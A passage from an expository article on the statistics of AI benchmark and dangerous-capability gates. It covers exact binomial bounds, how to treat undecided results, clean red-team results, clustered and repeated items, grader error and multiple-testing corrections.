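With more than 139 wrong answers, any share of 95% or more satisfies both parts, so the bound has no further effect. With fewer than 35, a model cannot fail this part of the screen. Cacioli tested 20 models on 452 two-choice questions, and half of them gave fewer than 35 wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but its lower bound was only about 80%, so its verdict was indeterminate. Overall, 15 models were valid, four were indeterminate and one was invalid. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

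The paper first appeared in April 2026. The corrected version from November keeps the thresholds but changes the definition of "valid". An earlier version of the software called a signal valid whenever no warning fired. In simulations, a model that kept a random 80% of its answers, regardless of whether they were right, counted as valid about half the time. The current version also requires statistical evidence that the model is more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones, which lowers that rate to 2% or 3%.

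### When crossing the threshold means danger

The same flaw, treating a lack of evidence as good news, is more serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, where crossing the threshold triggers restrictions or extra safeguards. Suppose a model makes 96 attempts at a dangerous task and the threshold is a 50% success rate. With 57 or more successes, the lower bound is above 50%, which shows that the model has crossed the threshold. With 39 or fewer, the upper bound is below 50%, which shows that it has not. With 40 to 56, the result is undecided.

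Requiring a lower bound above the threshold puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model's true score is high. This is the developer when a high score is desirable, since a weak result means no release, but it is whoever suspects the danger when a high score is dangerous, since a weak result then means no alarm. The next table gives the chance of an alarm under four rules.

| Alarm if | Successes | True rate 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
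|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound above 50% | 57 or more | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 22% | 59% |
| Score at least 50% | 48 or more | 3.0% | 19% | 54% | 86% | 98% |
| Lower bound above 40% | 47 or more | 4.7% | 25% | 62% | 90% | 99% |
| Upper bound not below 50% | 40 or more | 41% | 78% | 96% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Under the first rule, a model that succeeds 55% of the time sets off the alarm in fewer than one test in four. If a developer's next two models have true rates of 55% and 60% and it tests each on new items, there is a 32% chance that neither sets off the alarm. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats this delay as something to estimate in advance from the test's sensitivity. The delay is how much further AI will progress before anyone detects that it has crossed the threshold.

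The usual remedy is a safety buffer. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers choose a buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and then look for a test result that would indicate that a model is still that far from the dangerous level. The third row of the table shows a simple version with a ten-point buffer. It raises the chance of an alarm from 4% to 62% for a model with a true rate of 50%, but a quarter of models with a true rate of 45% also set off the alarm.

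### Showing that a capability is absent

A model's failure to set off the first alarm is not evidence that it lacks the capability, yet developers do declare models below their thresholds. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Anthropic judged the model unable to replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Developers don't always say what would count as crossing a threshold. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes OpenAI's report on o3 for placing the model below the company's high-risk threshold without explaining which results would have changed that conclusion.

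To show that a model's success rate is below a threshold, the upper bound has to fall below that threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue in their ICML 2026 paper that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do so at a rate that matters for policy. Power here is the chance that the upper bound falls below the threshold when the true rate is below it. In the 50% example, a model with a true rate of 40% has a 59% chance of getting 39 or fewer successes, and a model with a true rate of 35% has a 90% chance.

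Low thresholds are harder to test against. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of a model that writes code able to spread through a computer network and do damage, with the threshold set at success in 10% of attempts. In 96 attempts, 16 or more successes show that the model's rate is above 10%, and four or fewer show that it is below. A model with a true success rate of 5% gets four or fewer in only 47% of such tests.

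For serious harms, the tolerable rate is often far below 10%, and the best possible test result is no harmful outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what that result establishes when testers deliberately try to provoke harmful outputs. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, the exact 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A bound below 1% requires 299 prompts with no harmful outputs, and a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995, which is more than any of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed contains. The next table gives the probability of seeing no harmful outputs at several true harm rates.

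| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Kaur objects both to people who dismiss clean results and to people who overstate them. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% harm rate as from one with a 1% rate, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

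Exactly one harmful output among the 520 is also about seven times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a 1% rate would produce five on average. A single harmful output is therefore compatible with the claim that the rate is below 1%, but if testers can reproduce it, it refutes the claim that the model can't do the task at all.

A clean result is also weak evidence if the testers' method would have missed the capability. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, and writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the method succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because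 it counts harmless answers as harmful, the factor falls to 1.5.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. This is compatible with the exact binomial upper bound, which applies only to the success rate with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the testers used. Someone with better tools may get a higher rate from the same model, and more trials with the old tools would not reveal it.

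### Should an undecided result count as crossed?

With 96 attempts and a 50% threshold, the undecided range covers 17 possible scores, and a model close to the threshold scores in that range about nine times in ten. The rule for handling undecided models is therefore one of the most important parts of a capability gate.

There is a good case for treating undecided results as if they had crossed the threshold. A missed danger may do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard, and the error level can reflect that. If a model counts as having crossed only when its lower bound is above 50%, a developer that makes just four attempts can never get that result, because a model at exactly 50% succeeds on all four 6.25% of the time. The developer then benefits from weak tests. If undecided results count as crossed, the developer has a reason to run enough trials to get a decisive result.

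The errors that the binomial model omits also tend to make dangerous models look safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that later changes, such as better software around a model, can make it more capable than it was in the test, so an argument that a model is incapable needs a large margin. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly holds that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. Anthropic set a precedent for such caution when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, a step it called precautionary and provisional. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible.

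However, false alarms would be frequent. In the 50% example, 78% of models with a true rate of 45% would face restrictions, as would 41% of those at 40%. Some would be less dangerous than their scores suggest, because the test is usually a proxy. A model that answers multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen can't necessarily help an amateur make one. If the restrictions are burdensome and most of the restricted models turn out to be harmless, people may stop taking the alarm seriously.

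The policy would also make the test pointless for very low thresholds. Bringing the upper bound on a harm rate below 0.001% takes about 300,000 prompts without a harmful response, so on any feasible benchmark every model would count as having crossed, whatever its results. Kaur says that in such cases developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the rule separates the verdict from the response. When the data do not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, the developer should record the verdict as "undecided", because reporting a crossing would mislead anyone who later uses the result. The developer can still respond as if the model had crossed, at least where the possible harm is severe and the safeguards can be lifted later. For less serious harms, closer monitoring during a limited release may be enough.

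The developer also needs a way to end a provisional response. A larger second test is realistic if the model's true rate is 40%, since about 160 attempts would give an 80% chance of bringing the upper bound below 50%. At a true rate of 45%, the same chance requires more than 600 attempts. The developer should fix the size of the second test beforehand, because adding attempts until the bound drops below the threshold would raise the error rate.

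## When items are not independent draws

The exact bound treats the 96 items as independent random draws. Whether that is right depends first on which accuracy evaluators want the score to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on these 96 questions alone, while generalized accuracy is accuracy on all questions like them. The true pass rate *p* in a gate is a generalized accuracy.

### Fixed questions or a wider population

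Suppose a model's answers vary from run to run. It always gets 72 of the 96 items right, and it gets each of the other 24 right one time in five. On average it answers 72 + 4.8 = 76.8 items correctly, so its benchmark accuracy is 80%. Only 24 items can change its score, so the number it gets right has a standard deviation of about 2.0 items, compared with 3.9 for a binomial distribution with 96 trials and an 80% success rate.

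In general, if π<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of a right answer on item *i* and *p̄* is the average of these chances, the variance of the number correct is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(1-\pi_i) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(\pi_i-\bar p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second grows as the items differ more in difficulty, so a fixed set of unequal items always gives a smaller variance than the binomial. Statisticians call the resulting distribution Poisson-binomial.

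The exact rule is therefore too strict for benchmark accuracy. The model in the example reaches the passing count of 84 about 0.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% under the binomial. A passing count of 81 would keep its false-pass rate below 5%, but evaluators could only establish that if they knew its chance of answering each item correctly. The exact rule keeps the rate below 5% without that knowledge, because Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, for a given average chance of a right answer, no mix of item difficulties makes a score this far above the average more likely than it is under the binomial.

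If the model gives the same answers every time, its score is its exact accuracy on the benchmark, and no confidence bound is needed. A score of 77 out of 96, for example, shows that its accuracy on those questions exceeds 80%.

For generalized accuracy, the binomial variance is right even when items differ in difficulty. If a quarter of the population consists of hard items, one random set of 96 might contain 18 of them and another 30. This variation between sets adds exactly the variance that is missing when the set is fixed. The calculation does require random selection, however, and benchmark items are rarely a random sample of any population. An author writes the questions that come to mind and may discard the ones that every model gets right. As with Epstein's clinical questions, the bound then applies only to questions that this author would write.

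### NIST's mixed models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) compares ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using simulations and the answers of 22 models to GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary, the usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, is much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question several times narrows the interval for generalized accuracy, and a generalized linear mixed model narrows it further.

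A mixed model estimates how much the items differ instead of treating every answer alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) writes out a model of this type for comments on scientific papers, with a separate term for each paper. With a term for each benchmark item instead, it becomes

$$\log\frac{P(y_{ij}=1)}{1-P(y_{ij}=1)} = \beta_j + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\sigma_u^2).$$

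Here *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if model *j* answers item *i* correctly, β<sub>*j*</sub> measures the model's ability and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how easy the item is. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. This form assumes that ability and easiness add on that scale, so an item that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. It also assumes that easiness follows a normal curve across items, and that a model's answers are independent given its ability and the easiness of each item. NIST acknowledges that mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average, but says they also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

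The fitted model can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

A pass/fail gate would gain less from the mixed model. When one model answers each item once, the data don't show how much its chance of success varies between items, so the mixed model can't improve on the binomial count. It needs repeated runs or other models' answers to the same items. If evaluators use other models' answers, the candidate's verdict could depend on which models they include.

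β<sub>*j*</sub> gives the model's chance of passing an item of median difficulty, which can differ from its average over all items. If β<sub>*j*</sub> corresponds to 90% and σ<sub>*u*</sub> is 2, the average is only about 80%, because the hard items lower it by much more than the easy ones raise it. A gate with a threshold for the true pass rate has to compare this average with the threshold.

### Four questions about each text

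Suppose the 96 items are reading questions, with four questions about each of 24 source texts. A model that misunderstands a text will probably get several of its questions wrong. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, the texts). It ranges from 0, where the model's result on one question doesn't help predict its results on the other three, to 1, where the model gets all four right or all four wrong.

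With *m* questions about each text, every answer is correlated with *m* − 1 others, and the variance of the score grows by a factor that the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}.$$

For ρ = 0.5 and four questions per text, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 96 items carry as much information as about 38 independent ones (96/2.5). Approximate confidence intervals should be √2.5 times as wide, or about 58% wider.

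Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough method, and prefers a beta-binomial model. In that model, each text has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p*. The following table uses the beta-binomial model for everything except the effective sample size and the last column.

| ρ | Effective sample size | False-pass rate at 80% with 84 to pass | Correct answers needed for 5% | Lower bound for 96 of 96 | Same bound from effective sample size |
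|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 3.8% | 84 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 8.2% | 86 | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 14% | 87 | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 24 | 26% | 92 | 88.3% | 88.3% |

At ρ = 0.5, the ordinary passing count produces nearly four times as many false passes as it does with independent items, and a perfect score is no longer enough to meet a 95% threshold.

The two estimates of the perfect-score bound at ρ = 0.5 differ by 1.6 points because the design effect describes the variance of a score, while the bound depends on one extreme outcome. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows similarly, for a related problem, that an effective sample size gives an equivalent variance to a first approximation and cannot replace *n* exactly in a coverage guarantee. It also found that a dataset has no single effective sample size. In one experiment with documents, the same 1,000 rows were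 equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Evaluators should therefore be careful about applying a ρ estimated from a weak model to a strong one.

### How large the correlation is in practice

The correlation can be very large when software generates many questions from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. The design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample size of roughly 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, the half-width of the 95% interval rose from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so three leading models within a point of one another were no longer distinguishable.

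Bayizere's project on urgent messages from patients had an even more extreme case. Its evaluation set contained 17,942 messages, but a generator had built them all from nine sentences by changing greetings, times and closing lines. If we count sentences rather than messages, a perfect score is nine out of nine, which gives an exact lower bound of only about 72%, even though nearly 18,000 right answers would look conclusive. Bayizere's gate counts distinct sentences and returns no verdict on this set.

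Correlation between items does not always affect the standard errors much. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked for correlation in votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Few votes there share a prompt, and allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference to the standard errors. But the paper also explains that when correlation is strong, collecting more data from the same cluster helps little, because the cluster's effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation within the cluster.

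For 24 texts and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size can't exceed 48, however many questions are written about each text. Ten questions per text, 240 in all, would be equivalent to about 44 independent items, fewer than the 96 from writing one question about each of 96 unrelated texts.

### What to do with 24 texts

If the benchmark already exists, there are several ways to account for the texts. The next table compares four rules for an 80% threshold, assuming the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5.

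| Rule | Needed to pass | False-pass rate at 80% | Power at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the texts | 84 of 96 questions | 14% | 75% |
| Use the beta-binomial model | 87 of 96 questions | 4.9% | 53% |
| Use one question per text, chosen at random beforehand | 23 of 24 questions | 3.3% | 29% |
| Count a text as correct only if all four answers are right | 23 of 24 texts | under 0.1% | 4% |

Using one question per text restores independence and needs no estimate of ρ, but discards three-quarters of the answers. Requiring all four answers to be right is so strict because it tests the pass rate on texts instead of questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly gets all four right on only about 81% of the texts. This rule makes sense if users need the whole text handled correctly, but then the threshold should be set for texts from the start.

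The beta-binomial rule has the most power of the three rules that limit false passes to 5%, but it requires a value for ρ. Twenty-four texts give a poor estimate of ρ, especially for a strong model that makes few mistakes. The evaluators could estimate it from earlier models' results on similar questions and fix a cautious value in advance.

Another method estimates the standard error from the spread of the 24 texts' scores. It doesn't need ρ, but the result depends heavily on a few texts. Suppose a model gets 87 of 96 items right. If eight of its nine mistakes come from two texts that it got entirely wrong, the lower bound is about 81%. If the nine mistakes fall in nine different texts, it is about 86%. With so few texts, chance alone can produce either pattern. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow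 for clustering. With 11 to 20 clusters, not many fewer than the 24 here, tests at a nominal 5% level have false-positive rates of 8% to 12%.

Cluster resampling applies the bootstrap to whole texts. Here it draws 24 texts with replacement and keeps each text's four answers together. This preserves the correlation between answers, whatever its form, but loses the exact bound's accuracy in small samples. After a perfect score the lower bound is still 100%, as with the ordinary bootstrap. Arawjo simulated many small evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) and warns against bootstrap intervals for those with fewer than 100 items.

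Mixed models can include a term for each text, but they also have to estimate the variation between texts from just 24 texts, and Arawjo notes that such models are hard to fit to small evaluation datasets. For a pass decision on 96 items, the beta-binomial count of 87 seems the most practical choice. If nobody can justify a value for ρ, using one question per text is safer.

### Ten runs of the same 96 items

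Language models often give different answers to the same question, so evaluators run a benchmark several times and average the results. Ten runs of 96 items produce 960 answers, but not 960 independent items. The variance of the average score over *R* runs has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nR}.$$

The between-item variance, σ<sub>*B*</sub>², measures how much the chance of a right answer varies across items. The within-item variance, σ<sub>*W*</sub>², measures how inconsistent the model is on a single item. They add up to *p*(1 − *p*), and ρ is now the between-item share of that total. More runs per item reduce only the within-item contribution to the variance of the average score.

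Suppose a model always gets 75% of the items in a population right and gets each of the rest right one time in five. Its true pass rate is 80%, the between-item variance is 0.12, the within-item variance is 0.04, and ρ is 0.75. The standard deviations of its average score on 96 items are as follows.

| What the score estimates | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the fixed questions | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 0 |
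| Accuracy on the population | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |

Treating the ten runs as 960 independent items gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. That is too large for the pass rate on these fixed questions and far too small for the pass rate on the population of questions they were drawn from. With an 80% threshold, the exact rule for 960 independent items passes a model that gets at least 789 answers right (82.2%). This model's true pass rate is exactly 80%, but it would pass about 28% of the time.

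The design-effect formula also works here, with runs in place of questions per text. The 960 answers are worth 960/(1 + 9 × 0.75), or about 124 independent items, and more runs could not raise that above 128. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated runs of coding tasks. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models mention individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. This correction applied to comparisons between prompts. For comparisons between models, it would have been in the wrong direction, because all four models answered the same prompts and the shared difficulty cancelled out.

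Repeated runs therefore help more on some tasks than on others. NIST describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On *Penguins in a Table*, which asks about small tables of data, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. On *Formal Fallacies*, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, the reverse was true. Extra runs should help more with *Formal Fallacies*, and extra questions more with *Penguins in a Table*.

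Evaluators who run each prompt several times must also say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, the model gave such a response in only about half of its samples. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but the card doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

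Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by choosing the official run beforehand and applying the exact rule to its 96 answers. They can then use the other runs to find items that the model answers inconsistently.

### Budgets for certifying a compressed model

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then claim that it is as good as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, asks how many items it takes to support that claim. The developer must first declare a margin *m*, the largest difference in accuracy that would not matter. If the two models answer the same items, and their true accuracies are equal, the number of items required for 80% power at a 5% error level is

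$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Items on which they agree cancel out of the difference. In public data on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, compressed models typically disagreed with their originals in this way on 14% of items. Certifying a two-point margin would therefore take about 2,160 items. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would raise this to more than 7,700.

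Over the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the median disagreement was 12%. At that rate, the formula implies that 96 items can certify a margin no smaller than about 8.8 points. In 145 of the comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. An identical score on a small benchmark is therefore not enough reason to extend the original model's pass to its compressed version.

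Singh also works out the case where one answer isn't enough to score an item, so the score is a success rate estimated from several attempts. The evaluation then has two sample sizes, the number of items and the number of completions per item. More completions reduce the estimation error within each item, as in the formula for repeated runs, but the usual sample-size tables cover only the number of items. Using the same random seeds for both models may reduce the error further, because some of it then cancels out.

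A grader that is itself a language model adds a third budget, for repeated judgements. If its errors have variance σ<sub>*j*</sub>² and a correlation of *r* between the two models' answers to the same item, the variance of the observed difference is

$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + 2\sigma_j^2(1-r).$$

Suppose the true variance of the difference between two models is 0.10 and the judge's error variance is 0.05 for each model. If the judge's errors on the two models are uncorrelated, the total variance is 0.20, which doubles the number of items required. If their correlation is 0.8, the total is 0.12, and the number of items rises by only a fifth. Singh derives these extensions but has not tested them on data. Shared errors cancel only when two models are compared, so a gate that compares one model with a fixed threshold does not benefit.

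### Errors in grading

The formula for judge noise treats grading errors as random variation around the right score, but they can also shift the average, sometimes by a lot. In a small side study on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output. The reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

For right-or-wrong items, two numbers describe a grader. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the chance that it accepts a right answer, and its specificity, *c*, is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. A model with true pass rate *p* gives right answers with probability *p*, of which the grader accepts a share *s*. It gives wrong answers with probability 1 − *p*, of which the grader accepts a share 1 − *c*. The observed pass rate is therefore

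$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p).$$

Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. A model with a true pass rate of 80% then has an expected observed rate of 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 85%. Its chance of having at least 84 of 96 items marked correct is 30%, compared with 3.8% with an error-free grader.

The exact bound limits the error in estimating *q* but not the difference between *q* and *p*. Adding items makes the problem worse. On 960 independent items, the rule requires 789 correct answers, and the same model would pass about 99% of the time.

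A high rate of agreement with human graders does not remove the problem either. Each grader in this table correctly marks 90% of the answers from a model with an 80% pass rate.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed pass rate | Chance of passing the 80% gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 100% | 70% | under 0.1% |
| 93.75% | 75% | 80% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 84% |

The effect depends on whether wrongly accepted answers outnumber wrongly rejected ones, which an agreement rate doesn't show. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For several common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For binary scores and Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement measure, some risk remained.

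If we knew *s* and *c*, we could correct the threshold by putting it through the same formula, then compare the bound with the result. For the grader with 75% specificity, the 80% threshold becomes 85%, and the passing count rises from 84 to 88. But sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If humans check 20 wrong answers and find that the grader rejected 15, the exact two-sided 95% interval for its specificity runs from 51% to 91%. The corrected threshold could be from about 82% to 90%.

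The grader's error rates may also change with the model. A grader checked on clear answers may do worse when another model's answers ramble. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) gives the grader a separate sensitivity and specificity at each compression level, and uses human labels to test whether they differ.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which combines many automatic grades with a smaller set of human ones. For a pass rate, the simplest version takes the automatic pass rate over all answers and adds the average of the human grade minus the automatic grade on the answers that have both. The final interval allows for uncertainty in that correction. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human grades.

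Asking the same judge several times can average out random mistakes, but it can't replace human labels, because a judge that misunderstands the marking criteria will repeat its error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgements. It calculates the correlation between them separately for right and wrong answers, because pooling the answers would make an accurate judge's judgements look highly correlated simply because it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

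With only 96 answers, the best remedy is probably for people to grade all of them, preferably without knowing which model wrote them or how close it is to the threshold. They also need to check the answer key, because even careful graders give wrong marks when the key is wrong, as Epstein's corrections to his clinical benchmark showed.

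## Several benchmarks, many candidates, retries and early stopping

On the 96-item benchmark with an 80% threshold, a model whose true pass rate is exactly 80% has a 3.8% chance of reaching the passing count of 84 in a single attempt. Developers often run several benchmarks, test many candidates, or retry after a failure. These extra tests can raise the false-pass rate, depending on how the decision rule combines their results.

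### Requiring all, some or any of several benchmarks

Take three benchmarks of 96 items, on coding, billing questions and medical rules, each with a passing count of 84. If a model must pass all three, each benchmark can keep the full 5% error level. A model that should fail has a true pass rate at or below the threshold on at least one benchmark, *i*. It can't pass the gate without passing benchmark *i*, so

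$$P(\text{passes all}) \le P(\text{passes benchmark } i) \le \alpha.$$

This holds however closely the three results are related. Statisticians call the rule an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives the same proof, with conditions under which the error rate reaches *α*. In our example, the worst case is a model exactly at the threshold on one benchmark and almost certain to pass the other two. It passes the gate 3.8% of the time. A model at the threshold on all three passes 0.006% of the time if the results are independent. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the equivalent figure for two tests, *α*².

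Requiring a model to pass all three benchmarks makes a good model more likely to fail. A model with a true pass rate of 90% on every benchmark has an 84% chance of passing each one, but only a 59% chance of passing all three. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends adjusting the power of each test, not its error level, when every test must succeed. For an 80% chance of passing all three, the model needs about a 93% chance on each. By the normal approximation, this requires about 120 items per benchmark, compared with 83 for a single benchmark at 80% power.

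*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions another remedy, raising the error level of each test. Lowering each passing count to 83 would raise the 59% to 74%. But a model that is excellent at coding and billing and only at the threshold on medical rules would then pass 6.8% of the time, so this is a poor choice when each requirement matters on its own.

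If passing any one of three benchmarks is enough, a model at the threshold on all three passes 1 − (1 − 0.038)³, or 11%, of the time when the results are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests, so each benchmark is tested at 5%/3, or 1.67%. This works whether or not the results are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. A passing count of 85 has a false-pass rate of 2.0%, which is too high, and 86 has 0.9%, so the passing count rises to 86.

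A rule can also require *r* passes out of *k* benchmarks, to show that the true pass rate is above the threshold on at least *r* of them. In the worst case, the model is above the threshold on *r* − 1 benchmarks and certain to pass those. One lucky pass on the other *k* − *r* + 1 would then satisfy the rule, so dividing *α* by *k* − *r* + 1 is enough to keep the overall error rate at or below *α*.

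| Rule for three benchmarks | Error level for each | Passing count for each | Worst false-pass rate | Chance of passing at 90% on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all three | 5% | 84 | 3.8% | 59% |
| Pass any two | 2.5% | 85 | 3.9% | 84% |
| Pass any one | 1.67% | 86 | 2.8% | 95% |

The last two columns assume independent results. The three rules support different claims, and the last rule supports by far the weakest, which is only that the model exceeds the threshold on at least one benchmark.

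*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that multiple tests need a correction when any single significant result can establish a joint claim, but not when each test supports a separate claim. If the coding benchmark decides only whether to release a coding assistant, and the medical benchmark only whether to release a medical one, each decision keeps its 3.8% false-pass rate. A company with three such products at the threshold still has an 11% chance of wrongly releasing at least one, which may matter to its board even if it doesn't matter to the users of any one product.

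### Retries and the best of twenty candidates

Allowing a retry creates an any-of rule, because the model has to pass only one of the attempts. If a model that fails may try once more on 96 new items, a model at the threshold passes 7.5% of the time. Splitting the error level equally between the two attempts gives each a level of 2.5% and a passing count of 85, which lowers the rate to 3.9%. A model with 90% accuracy then passes 94% of the time and needs the second attempt in a quarter of cases. The rule has to fix the number of attempts beforehand and count all of them, including any that the developer abandoned or didn't report.

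Testing many candidates has the same effect. If a training run produces 20 candidates, all exactly at the threshold, and their results are independent, at least one passes 54% of the time. The median best score among them is 84 out of 96, which would look like a legitimate pass on its own. If all 20 take the same 96 items, an easy set helps all of them, so the chance of at least one pass is lower, but several tend to pass together. The average number of false passes is 0.77 in both cases.

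The Bonferroni correction allows each candidate a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which raises the passing count to 88. A candidate with 90% true accuracy then passes only 37% of the time. It's usually better to choose the most promising candidate on separate development items and test only that one on the benchmark. With only one candidate tested, and chosen without using the benchmark items, the passing count stays at 84 and a candidate with 90% true accuracy passes 84% of the time.

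### How strict should a gate with many tests be?

As with a single benchmark, the share of passes that are false depends on how many good models enter. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, studies this for gates that release a model if it passes at least *r* of *k* tests. He separates precision, the share of released models that are acceptable, from sensitivity, the share of acceptable models that the gate keeps. With *n*₊ acceptable and *n*₋ unacceptable candidates,

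$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_+\,\sigma}{n_+\,\sigma + n_-\,q},$$

where σ is the sensitivity and *q* is the chance that an unacceptable model gets through.

His main example has 10 acceptable candidates and 1,000 unacceptable ones. An unacceptable model passes any one test 30% of the time, and an acceptable one fails it 5% of the time. If the tests are independent and a model must pass all of them, eight tests are enough for 99% precision. An unacceptable model then passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, and an acceptable one with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. On average, 6.6 acceptable models and 0.07 unacceptable ones pass.

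Real benchmarks that are similar often miss the same flaws. Pollanen represents this by giving each candidate a hidden score on each test and correlating its scores across tests. The next table gives the number of tests needed for 99% precision when a candidate must pass all of them.

| Correlation between hidden scores | Tests needed | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
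| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

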